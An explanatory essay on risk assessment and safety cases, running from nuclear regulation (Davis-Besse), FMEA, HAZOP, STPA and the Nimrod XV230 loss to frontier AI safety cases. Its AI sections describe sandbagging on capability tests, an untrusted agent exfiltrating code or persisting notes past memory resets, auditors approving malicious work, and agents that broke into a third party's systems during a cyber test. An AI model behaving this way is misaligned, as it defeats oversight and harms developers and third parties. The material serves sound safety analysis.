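At least one member of the regulator's staff formally objected that the approval ignored the possibility of a pipe break and a grid failure at the same time (Lochbaum, *Nuclear Leaks*, 2017). If it had been working, the broken generator would have powered safety equipment within 40 seconds, whereas workers would need at least 20 minutes to start the substitutes by hand.

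### Davis-Besse and the corrosion nobody had modelled

The five tests worked much less well at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001, inspectors at another plant found dangerous cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The same company had made the Davis-Besse reactor, and all six of the company's other reactors had cracked nozzles and leaks. NRC staff had to decide whether to make Davis-Besse shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. They had no guidance for such a decision, so they borrowed Guide 1.174.

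According to the GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report by the audit office of Congress, the staff concluded in September 2001 that the plant failed four of the five tests, and by late November they had drafted a shutdown order. The owner, FirstEnergy, then offered to run the reactor slightly cooler, assign an operator to start emergency cooling if needed, and bring its refuelling shutdown forward from 31 March to 16 February 2002. The regulator accepted and dropped the order. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had badly corroded the reactor's lid.

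The staff had estimated that a further year of operation would raise the core damage frequency by 54 in a million, far into the highest region. They then scaled this down to about 5 in a million, in the middle region, because the plant would run for only about seven more weeks. The audit office's consultants thought the staff should have compared the unscaled figure with the guide. NRC (2004) replied that without scaling, seven weeks of operation would look as risky as a year. The arithmetic is fair, but by the same method a hazard ten times worse would have passed if the plant had run for less than a week.

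The uncertainty in the estimate was larger than this disagreement. NIRS (2002), an anti-nuclear group, quotes an assessment that put the increase between 1.1 and 130 in a million. That range runs from near the bottom of the middle region to far above its top, so the estimate could not show whether the plant passed.

None of these figures allowed for corrosion. The NRC explained that it relied on the owner for complete information, and that leaks at the six similar reactors had left only dry deposits, which do not corrode steel. In a later preliminary analysis, the NRC put the chance of core damage in the year before the discovery at 6 in 1,000. This estimate, which includes the risk from faults in pumps and in the system for recirculating cooling water, is about 110 times the staff's figure for a year of operation.

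The tests without numbers gave better warning. In September the staff had concluded that the plant failed the tests for defence in depth, safety margins and monitoring, because insulation hid some of the nozzles and the required inspections could therefore miss a crack. They could reach that conclusion without knowing about the corrosion. But the guide did not explain what to do when a plant failed some of the tests, or whether any test took priority, and GAO found no proper record of why the regulator had changed its mind.

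The NRC rejected much of this criticism. In an evaluation completed a year after the decision, its staff found that the plant had met four of the tests and that monitoring was irrelevant over six weeks. The staff called the combination of probabilistic and other factors a strength. It probably was one at Palo Verde, but at Davis-Besse the same flexibility let officials set aside a correct warning. Because the officials did not write down their reasons, nobody could check whether they had based their decision on the estimate.

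### What the estimates are good for, and who calculates them

PRA has been most useful for comparisons. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, analysts break down a plant's core damage frequency to find its main contributors. At the Surry plant in Virginia, for example, the main contributors in an earthquake were loss of grid power and leaking seals, so those were the places to look for improvements. The NRC also uses the estimates to compare reactors, decide when to send a special inspection team, and grade violations by colour from green to red.

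Grading a violation requires a risk estimate as well as a ranking, and owners and the regulator rarely agree on the estimate. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) compares their estimates for ten of the most serious violations since 2000. The owners' estimates averaged 12.7% of the regulator's, and the closest was half. Lochbaum thinks this is hardly better than in 1982, when the industry's estimates for the ten worst events of the previous decade averaged 11.8% of the regulator's. He endorses the remark "You can make probabilistic numbers prove anything," made by Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who had helped start the Reactor Safety Study.

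The gap has narrowed more than Lochbaum suggests. His 1982 average includes Three Mile Island, which both sides scored at 100% because the core had already melted. The other nine events average about 2%, so the typical gap has shrunk from a factor of about 50 to about eight. His recent sample also includes only cases the regulator had rated as serious, which makes the regulator's estimates look high. Still, a factor of eight is nearly as wide as a whole region in the guide, and the owners' figures were always lower.

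The Union of Concerned Scientists, the campaign group Lochbaum worked for, had earlier complained that the NRC required these calculations without setting minimum standards, and that the calculations ignored spent fuel. The NRC has since endorsed a detailed standard from two engineering societies, and it expects an owner's PRA to match the plant as built and operated. The limits in Guide 1.174 still cover only the reactor core.

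Another worry is that plant owners use PRA selectively, to drop expensive rules. Owners start the process by requesting a change to their licence, and they have little reason to ask for a stricter one. The NRC staff tell owners to look for requirements that should be tightened as well. They also point out that the commission could have let owners drop every measure not needed for adequate protection, but chose to allow only small increases in risk because the estimates are uncertain.

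Work that continued into 2026 would extend PRA to the list of design basis accidents itself. The NRC's *Plant-Specific Applicability of the Transition Break Size*, which cites a regulatory analysis filed that year, describes how an owner can qualify for alternative rules on emergency cooling. Under an earlier version of the rules, proposed by the commission in August 2009, owners would still apply the strict analysis to pipe breaks up to a certain size but could use more lenient assumptions for larger breaks, because they are rarer. This approach follows from the Reactor Safety Study's finding that small leaks matter more than huge ones. But it relies on the frequency of huge breaks, which is the kind of rare-event figure that the 1984 reviewers trusted least.

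### Conditions that make the method work

Risk-informed regulation depends on decades of records. Palo Verde's analysts could use national data on grid failures from 1986 to 2003 and the plant's own maintenance history. When the generator broke in 2016, Lochbaum could report that it was the fifth connecting-rod failure in that type of engine at an American nuclear plant.

The records stay useful because the designs change slowly. The generator dated from 1981, and engineers could update the plant's PRA whenever they altered something. Most requests also concern a small change to a familiar plant, so many errors in the model affect the risk estimates before and after the change about equally, and largely cancel out when the two are compared. Errors would not cancel this way in an estimate of the total risk from a new kind of system, such as a frontier AI model.

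The method also needs a regulator that can do its own calculations, inspect the plant and refuse owners' requests. Owners' risk estimates have consistently been lower than the NRC's, so a regulator without its own models would have had to accept them or reject them by intuition. At Davis-Besse, the NRC had the models and the authority to refuse, but it let the reactor keep running without knowing the condition of its lid, which no one had yet inspected.

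## Hazard lists in engineering and the Nimrod aircraft safety case

Engineers try to avoid omissions like the corrosion at Davis-Besse by building their lists systematically instead of asking a few experts what worries them. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they go through a system part by part. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they look for departures from normal operation. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they look for commands that could be unsafe even when every part works.

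A fuel tank shows how the methods differ. A pump fills the tank, a float sensor measures the fuel level, and a controller stops the pump when the tank is nearly full. If too much fuel comes in, a relief valve lets the excess out through a vent, which is a short distance above a hot pipe.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

The US military issued a procedure for FMEA in 1949, and carmakers still rely on the method. The analyst fills in a table with one row for each way that a part can fail:

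1. Name the part and what it should do.
2. Name a way in which it could fail.
3. Trace the effect on neighbouring parts and then on the whole system.
4. Note the likely causes, and any test or alarm that would reveal the failure.
5. Decide whether the failure needs a remedy and who will provide it.

The float sensor in the tank could stick in its low position. The controller would then keep the pump running until the tank overfilled and fuel escaped through the vent. In another row of the hazard list, the relief valve sticks shut and the tank bursts.

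An analyst who works this way is unlikely to overlook a part. But each row assumes that everything else works. A system with 1,000 parts has nearly 500,000 pairs of parts, and nobody writes a row for each pair, so engineers use fault trees to look for combinations of failures. FMEA also has no obvious row for an accident in which no part fails. For example, fuel might arrive faster than usual, the pump might take a moment to stop, and the relief valve might open as it should, letting fuel drip onto the hot pipe.

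### The risk priority number

Most teams also score each failure in the table from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection, where 10 means nobody is likely to catch the failure in time. They multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000. Many companies deal with the failures with the highest numbers first, or with every failure above a cut-off such as 100.

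| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rare, could kill someone | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| B: common, a nuisance | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |

A and B get the same priority, and with a cut-off of 100 the team could leave both alone.

These scores are ranks, so they show only that a severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3. Multiplying them treats the 9 as three times as bad, which nobody has established.

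Renumbering the scale can change which failure ranks first, even though the failures themselves stay the same. If the team scored everything from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, A would get 8 × 1 × 4 = 32 and B would get 2 × 5 × 4 = 40, so B would rank first. With scores from 2 to 11, A would get 180 and B would get 168, so A would rank first.

The steps between ranks are also uneven. In a table that American carmakers used for years, an occurrence rank of 2 meant about one failure in 150,000 and a 6 meant about one in 80. On that table, B happens 1,875 times as often as A, although its occurrence rank is only three times as high. If people are equally likely to catch both in time, A is the bigger risk only if it does more than 1,875 times as much harm. A death might well be that much worse than a rattling door, but the score of 90 doesn't show which risk is bigger.

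A PRA also multiplies numbers, but they are probabilities, so 0.02 means twice as likely as 0.01. The risk priority number looks like a similar estimate, but it multiplies scores, and a score twice as high doesn't mean twice as much of anything. In 2019 the American and German car industry associations replaced it in their joint handbook with a table that gives each combination of scores a high, medium or low priority, with most weight on severity.

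### HAZOP

ICI, a British chemical company, developed HAZOP in the 1960s. Designers, operators and maintenance staff go through drawings of a plant together. They divide it into sections, such as a vessel or a length of pipe, and agree what each section should do. The leader then applies a set of guide words to quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. For the pipe that fills the tank, the questions might begin like this:

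| Guide word | Departure from normal | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| None | No fuel flows | The pump runs dry and overheats |
| More | Fuel flows too fast | The tank overfills before the pump stops |
| Less | Fuel flows too slowly | Filling takes too long |
| Reverse | Fuel flows backwards | The tank drains into the supply line |
| As well as | Water comes in with the fuel | The engine stops |
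| Other than | The wrong fuel arrives | The engine is damaged |

For each departure that makes sense, the team discusses what could cause it, what would follow and whether the existing safeguards are good enough. If they are not, the team assigns someone to improve them.

The team starts from a departure rather than a broken part, so "more flow" leads to the overflow. The guide words only prompt questions, so whether anyone then thinks of the hot pipe depends on who is on the team. A mechanic who has seen fuel running down the outside of the tank will probably mention it, while a designer with only the drawing of the filling pipe may not. Dividing the plant into sections can also cause the team to miss a danger that involves two of them, such as a vent in one section and a hot pipe in the next.

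### STPA and accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA because of accidents in which no part had failed. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, the jolt of the legs unfolding caused the landing sensors to produce a brief signal, which the software registered as a touchdown, so it shut off the engines well above the surface. The engineers knew that the sensors could produce such signals, and the software did what its specification required.

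Leveson treats safety as a matter of control. A controller can be a person, a team or a computer program. It gives commands and receives feedback, and an accident can happen when it gives a command at the wrong moment or believes something false about the system. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out four stages:

1. List the losses that nobody is willing to accept and the hazards that could lead to them. Reversing each hazard gives a rule, such as "fuel must not reach the hot pipe".
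2. Draw a diagram of the controllers, their commands and their feedback.
3. Consider how each command could be unsafe: if nobody gives it, if giving it causes the hazard, if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

For the tank, one example of an unsafe command is "stop the pump" given too late. At the fourth stage, the analyst might find that the crew now uses a faster pump, so a delay that used to be harmless lets the tank overflow, even though the sensor and the controller work as they always have.

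STPA does not normally use probabilities. The analyst assumes the worst plausible conditions and ignores existing safeguards until the fourth stage. This stops people from dismissing a problem early because it seems unlikely, but it produces a long list of problems with no built-in way to tell which matter most.

The work need not take much staff time. Mylius describes a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months, applying STPA to the reliability of an online service. They found design defects, and the trial's conclusion was that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

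### Comparisons between the methods

In a controlled experiment published in 2015, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students apply STPA, FMEA and fault trees to three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students covered a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA, but it took them longer. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. Experienced analysts might have got different results, because much of FMEA depends on knowing how parts tend to fail.

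Sulaman and colleagues (2019) compared FMEA and STPA on a car system that brakes to avoid a collision. Both methods found almost every type of hazard, but FMEA found more component failures and STPA found more software errors. This suggests that the methods complement each other, although a single system is a small sample.

Counting hazards is a weak way to compare methods. One analyst may record as five hazards what another records as one, and a method that finds 50 trivial problems is worse than one that finds the single problem that kills people. A better test is whether a method finds a real accident that the analysts don't know about. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, ran such a comparison on a nuclear plant's control system. By the account of Leveson, who invented STPA, only the STPA team found a sequence of events that had already occurred at a plant.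 The result is impressive, but it covers only one event.

### Can software have a failure probability?

Leveson also objects to putting probabilities on software and design errors. Engineers can work out a failure rate for pumps by counting how many wear out, but software does not wear out. When software contributes to an accident, it has usually run exactly as programmed, and the mistake is in the instructions. Engineers can correct the mistakes they know about and have no data on the rest. Leveson complains that analysts either leave software out of a PRA or include a figure with no sound basis.

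In 2009 Brookhaven National Laboratory convened a panel of software reliability experts for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which concluded that software failures belong in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). An error in a program stays the same, but the conditions that trigger it occur unpredictably. If those conditions combine on one flight in 10,000, the program fails on one flight in 10,000. PRA practitioners add that leaving software out of the calculation amounts to giving it a failure probability of zero.

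The panel's reasoning shows that the probability exists, but it is hard to measure. To show by testing alone that a program fails less than once in 10,000 uses, engineers need about 30,000 tests that are typical of real use, without a failure. If the program or its use then changes, much of that evidence no longer applies. So Leveson's objection is strongest for systems that change quickly, and weaker for a reactor shutdown program that does the same simple job for decades.

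### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had got into a dry bay, a compartment beside one of the tanks, and touched a duct carrying hot air from the engines.

The Nimrod's safety case was completed the year before the aircraft was lost. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturer, listed and assessed the hazards. A project team at the Ministry of Defence then dealt with those that remained, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that competent work on the safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

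Such a safety case centres on a hazard log. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* defines this as a continually updated record of a system's hazards and possible accidents, including how people are managing each one. When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning nobody had rated the risk. These figures come from the inquiry's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Many of the open entries contained only a vague recommendation for further work.

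One of the entries, H73, concerned a fire caused by the hot duct. BAE Systems had left it open and unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately hid the number of unfinished entries from its customer and gave the impression that the job was complete. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The project team later rated H73 "Tolerable".

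That rating depended on a judgement about probability. At a meeting in August 2004, the hazard assessors graded an explosion in the dry bay "improbable", according to a report of the inquest archived by News Sniffer. Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team, told the inquest that the correct grade was higher and would have called for further action.

So the team had listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft. They had given it a number and a rating, and a reader who only checked whether the log mentioned a fire in the dry bay would have been satisfied. The mistakes were in the answer to the hazard, as the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* shows in detail:

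| Statement in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and put out fires protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it routinely in flight to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler | Some parts had no insulation, and in other places it had gaps or was in poor condition |
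| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 |

Anyone could have disproved the first three by looking at an aircraft or talking to a crew. Hardly anyone at the Nimrods' base in Scotland knew the safety case existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

The fourth was wrong by a large factor. At one leak per million flying hours, it would take more than 3,400 aircraft flying continuously to produce 30 leaks a year. If the rate was for each coupling, and an aircraft had 100 couplings, it would still take 34 aircraft flying continuously.

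Haddon-Cave, however, thought the fuel that caught fire most likely came from an overflow during refuelling, and considered a leak only the second most likely source. On this account, a relief valve on another tank let out excess fuel, which ran back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped into the bay. The safety case missed this route, although crews had already seen fuel come out of the valve during refuelling and re-enter the aircraft further along.

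The valve and the duct worked as their designers intended. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, thinks it at least as likely as not that no part of XV230 failed. Even a perfect FMEA might therefore have missed the cause. A HAZOP team that discussed "more flow" might have found it if the team included someone from a refuelling crew. STPA could also have led an analyst to the cause, since it requires asking what happens if the flow of fuel stops too late.

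The log included the fire but left out the most likely way for it to start. Most hazard lists have this problem to some degree, because a short, general entry covers many possible causes and gives the impression that someone has examined them all.

### Thirty years without a fire

According to Haddon-Cave, everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case then became a matter of filling in forms to confirm what they thought they knew.

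The record was weaker evidence than it seemed. By the usual statistical rule, 30 years without such a fire shows only that the rate is probably below about one in ten per year for the whole fleet. The relevant record was also shorter, because BAE Systems' predecessor fitted the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. By 2005 the fleet had used it for some 16 years, which gives a limit of nearly one in five per year. The RAF also began flying its Nimrods much more intensively in the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

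In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The safety case was unfinished at the time, so H73 could still have been reopened.

A numerical estimate would have helped only if its inputs had been better. The probability of a fire depends on how often fuel gets into the bay and how much of the time the duct is hot enough to ignite it. An estimate based on the safety case's figures would have looked more rigorous than the word "improbable" but been just as wrong, because both inputs would have been far too small. For example, if starting the engines took six minutes of a ten-hour flight, assuming that the duct was hot only during starting would have reduced the estimate by a factor of 100.

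A numerical estimate is easier to test than the word "improbable", so it might be more likely to prompt someone to check. The Nimrod safety case gave a failure rate of once in a million flying hours, which the maintenance records contradicted, but nobody compared the two.

The accident also bears on the dispute about design errors. The flaw was present for years, so asking how probable it was makes little sense. The uncertain part was how often overflowing fuel would reach a hot duct, the kind of probability the Brookhaven panel had in mind. That probability rose as crews refuelled more often, so the fleet's past record was a poor guide to it, as Leveson would expect.

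In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for its part, admitted failing to follow its own procedures and apologised unreservedly.

### Do safety cases encourage false confidence?

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, takes the Nimrod as a warning about safety cases in general. People who set out to argue that a system is safe will notice the evidence that supports this and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. They can always find some supporting evidence. Leveson would rather engineers tried to show that a system is unsafe, and she sees little evidence that safety cases work.

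Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who are safety engineers, reply that some of these objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that companies only ever write a safety case once the design is finished. The Nimrod safety case, however, was written more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service. Habli and colleagues accept that confirmation bias is a real danger, but note that one could raise the same doubts about any safety activity. This is fair, since little evidence supports FMEA and PRA either, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide how much to trust a particular safety case.

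In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), Haddon-Cave is as harsh as Leveson about the safety cases he saw. He describes glossy volumes, written by consultants for a fee, that gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. But he calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended shorter ones, written in-house with the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He also wanted to call them "risk cases" so that authors would not start by assuming safety, but Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence rejected the new name.

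The new name would probably have changed little. The Nimrod's log already listed dangers, and the people who wrote it still assumed that the aircraft was safe. They lacked someone with the time, knowledge and authority to reject a bad answer. QinetiQ nominally had that role. The Military Aviation Authority now warns that organisations often have people who can write a safety case but nobody who can properly challenge one.

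In the British Civil Aviation Authority's guidance *CAP 760* (2010), the analyst rates how severe and how likely each hazard's consequences are before assembling the safety case. The Nimrod safety case included hazards that had not been fully rated.

### STPA applied to frontier AI

FMEA is difficult to apply to an AI model because the model has no list of parts with known functions. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that developers fit billions of internal values to data and have no blueprint of the result. The system around the model is easier to describe. It includes filters, monitoring programs, staff who review alerts and managers who can switch the model off. STPA suits this system because the analyst can treat the model as one controller among several without knowing how it works inside.

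Mylius found that AI companies' published safety policies mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting as ways to identify hazards, but no systematic method. He then tried STPA on a published sketch of a safety case. In the sketch, an AI company lets an agent that it does not fully trust write code and run experiments on confidential material, while other programs and a human auditor check its work. Mylius started with 18 hazards from an existing threat analysis and worked through one, in which the agent sends secret code outside the company.

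He went through the commands in this arrangement and recorded how each could be unsafe. Four of the results give an idea of the range:

- Staff take too long to shut the agent down after it tries to send code out.
- The program that should clear the agent's memory between tasks does not clear it fully.
- The human auditor approves malicious work as trustworthy.
- The agent saves notes in ordinary files and reads them after its memory has been cleared.

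The last one most resembles the Nimrod's overflow valve. The file storage works as intended, and the memory reset may too, but together they let the agent carry information from one task to the next. An analyst who checked each safeguard separately could easily conclude that both were sound. The first concerns the staff, so no test of the model's skills would reveal it.

These findings added ways that one of the 18 hazards could come about, which is the kind of detail missing from entry H73. They added no new hazards, because Mylius took the list as given. He concludes that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss, and recommends it as a check on existing practices such as capability tests. But his study is a demonstration, and he picked the examples to show variety rather than importance. A stronger test would give the same system to several teams using different methods,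 without telling them about a failure that had already happened.

Mylius also argues that a developer cannot be highly confident of having found every significant risk without a systematic method. That seems right, but a systematic method can miss risks too, because the analyst can examine only the controllers and commands in the diagram. If a company forgets to include an outside contractor who can also restart the agent, the later stages will not reveal that danger, however carefully they are done.

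Another difficulty is that long hazard lists mix serious failures with minor ones. The same table covers stolen code and an auditor's check that stays open too long and holds up other work. Mylius records which hazards each unsafe command could lead to, so that a company can set priorities. But this shows only how bad the result might be, and someone still has to judge how likely it is. For this reason, Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support decisions that weigh risk against cost and benefit.

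Mylius expects language models to take over part of the analysis, which would reduce the work of producing long lists. But the lists would be no easier to read, and the Nimrod's reviewers had approved reports they never opened.

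## The UK AI Security Institute's template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber skills

In November 2024, researchers from AISI (then the AI Safety Institute) and the Centre for the Governance of AI published the first detailed template for a frontier AI safety case. Earlier papers had sketched parts of such a case. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) followed a single argument from its top claim down to the test results.

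The template sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. This argument has to hold even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues chose this kind of argument because it was the simplest and best understood. Developers were already relying on it, often implicitly.

### From the top claim to the test results

The argument runs through five steps:

1. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
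2. The developer divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones.
3. For conventional attacks, the developer lists "risk models", each of which combines a type of attacker, a method of harm and a target.
4. For each risk model, the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are safe tests of the skills the attack would need.
5. The developer tests the model and argues that its scores are too low for it to be of dangerous help.

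Goemans and colleagues rank attackers in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced nation state. In their worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure like a power or water system. The next tier up is an apprentice with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. The developer has to show that the model would not raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level.

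The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. One set tests whether the model can discover flaws, and another tests whether it can exploit them. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search.

A model with dangerous cyber skills might still get a low score. The testers may have written weak prompts or left out useful tools, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues recommend training the model further on worked solutions, which should reveal hidden skills in either case. They also list eight defeaters for the argument. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure could pick tasks the model is bad at. Another is that a nation state may have better training examples than the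 evaluators do.

Developers cannot test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of, so they promise to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. Two more defeaters are that the harm could come faster than the response and that developers have strong reasons not to shut down a product.

### Where the argument needs a complete list

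At almost every level, the developer breaks a claim into parts and adds a side-claim that the parts cover everything that matters.

| What the list has to cover | Support for its completeness |
|---|---|
| Every major kind of danger from the model, of which cyberattacks are one | Outside assessments, or methods such as STPA and FMEA |
| Both types of cyberattack, conventional and novel | True by definition |
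| Every conventional attack pathway that could pose an unacceptable risk | Published risk models and outside experts |
| Everything that makes a task a good stand-in for a real attack | None; the template assumes it |
| Every relevant way of testing the model | Expert advice |
| Every reason a score could be misleadingly low | None; the template assumes it |

The second row is complete only because "novel" means anything that is not conventional. Kaplan and Garrick added a similar catch-all line, "other", to their table of risks, but they also estimated its probability.

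The third row is the hardest to defend because governments keep some attack methods secret, so a developer may be unable to discover them. To keep the list manageable, Goemans and colleagues let developers test only the "easiest" risk models, the ones that need the least skill. They reason that if an AI model can't help with an easy attack, it is unlikely to help with a hard one.

That assumption is sensible for people, but models don't always find the same things hard. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of an OpenAI model, reports that the model solved 30% of medium challenges and 39% of hard ones. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 14% of easy challenges, 15% of medium ones and 17% of hard ones. Small differences like these could be due to chance, but they give little support to the idea that failure on easy tasks rules out success on harder ones.

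Goemans and colleagues also pointed out two gaps in their template. It covers a model that makes an attacker more skilled, but not one that lets attackers of the same skill launch more attacks. It also leaves out AI systems that attack without a human attacker, a possibility they called speculative in 2024. Such an attack has since occurred. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents taking a cyber skills test broke into a third party's systems. A developer could have completed the template without considering this pathway.

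They call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases.

### Where a probability could enter

Goemans and colleagues deliberately used the word "unacceptable" in the top claim instead of a numerical limit. They thought that nobody could reliably check a model against such a limit, and that tying test scores to one would suggest more rigour than anyone could deliver.

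The drawback of describing risks in words is that the risks cannot be added up. A footnote in the template assumes that risks which are acceptable individually are also acceptable together. If each of twenty pathways had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leading to a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be about 1 in 50. A reviewer might accept the risk from each pathway but not the total, which the template does not estimate.

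A developer could also estimate a probability from the test results. If a model fails all 40 tasks in a set, its true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 7%. At that rate, an attacker who used the model against 50 similar targets might break into three or four. To estimate the harm, a developer would need to know how many people would try, how many targets they would choose and how much damage each success would do. Other researchers have since tried to estimate such quantities in numerical models of cyberattacks.

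*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), published eight months earlier, had allowed more use of numbers. It defines a safety case as an argument that the probability of catastrophe is below a limit, for example 0.1% over the period of deployment. Its method is modelled on FMEA. The developer describes the whole system, lists the unacceptable outcomes, justifies any assumptions about the setting (such as that nobody will steal the model), and divides the system into subsystems, one of which might be an AI agent together with a program that monitors it. The developer then assesses the risk from each subsystem acting alone, and then from subsystems acting together. Attaching probabilities to the claims is optional.

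Assessing the parts separately can mislead if many copies of a model are running. If each of n copies independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a million copies with a one-in-a-million chance each, this probability is 63%.

Clymer and colleagues reject this formula because developers would react to a failed attempt. In their simplified example, the developer withdraws every copy as soon as it catches one trying to cause a catastrophe. What matters then is whether an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one:

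P(success comes first) = P(success) / [P(success) + P(caught)]

If 1% of attempts succeed, the developer catches 90%, and the rest fail unnoticed, the answer is about 1.1%, no matter how many copies there are. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and come one at a time. But a model might learn from failures that went unnoticed, and many copies might attack at once, before anyone could react. Clymer and colleagues discuss both problems, and coordinated attacks are one reason for their final step.

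Clymer and colleagues' framework covers the whole system, whereas Goemans and colleagues examine the evidence for one claim in much more detail. Neither solves the completeness problem. Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team will inevitably miss some ways of causing harm, and they ask developers to show that the team is about as good at finding them as real attackers would be.

### Confidence in the argument

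Goemans and colleagues noted that each of their claims either holds or doesn't. They suggested giving each claim a probability and combining the results. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this on part of the template in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They were measuring argument confidence, which is the probability that a safety argument is sound.

The template uses a three-stage method that the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). The developer first builds a positive case, in which each claim follows logically from the claims and evidence below it. Critics then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and the developer has to answer them. Finally, someone records the remaining doubts and decides whether they are small enough to accept. The method assigns a probability only to an argument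 that has passed the logical checks.

Suppose that the top claim needs ten supporting claims, all of which must be true, and that the developer is 95% confident in each. There are two simple ways to combine them:

- If the claims are independent, multiply them: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60%.
- To get a guaranteed minimum, add up the doubts and subtract the total from 1: 1 − (10 × 0.05) = 0.50, or 50%.

Confidence in the top claim falls to 50% if each claim's 5% doubt covers a different way for the argument to fail. If the doubts overlap completely, perhaps because all ten claims depend on the same red team being competent, confidence stays at 95%. The 50% minimum holds however the claims are related, although Barrett and colleagues write that it assumes they are independent. It requires that the 95% figures are right and that the ten claims are enough to establish the top one.

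A confidence of 60% describes how reliable the safety argument is. It does not imply a 40% chance of harm, because the argument can be wrong about a model that never hurts anyone. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to the reliability of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sun have been right 95% of the time.

To get from one figure to the other, a decision-maker needs to know how dangerous the model would be if the argument were wrong. Suppose that a sound argument would establish a risk of one in ten million, the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, and that the risk would otherwise be 1 in 1,000. With 60% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is:

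(0.6 × 0.0000001) + (0.4 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0004, or about 1 in 2,500

Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Raising confidence to 95% would reduce the risk to about 1 in 20,000, still 500 times the limit. If the risk under a failed argument were 1 in 10 instead, 60% confidence would leave an overall risk of 1 in 25. Readers can't tell from an inability argument which of these figures to use, because the developer has only argued about what happens if the claims are true.

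### What happened when researchers tried it

Barrett and colleagues expanded part of the plan for handling novel attacks into three claims: monitoring detects a new kind of attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the model goes offline within one more day. Four assumptions link these claims to the evidence and to each other.

For illustration, they gave the three claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. Multiplying these with the probabilities of the four assumptions gave a confidence of 20%. Subtracting the total doubt across all seven parts from 100% gave a minimum below zero, which they rounded up to zero. To be 95% confident in the whole plan, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each part. That is hard to reach for a claim about how quickly managers will withdraw a profitable product, and this plan is only a small part of a full safety case.

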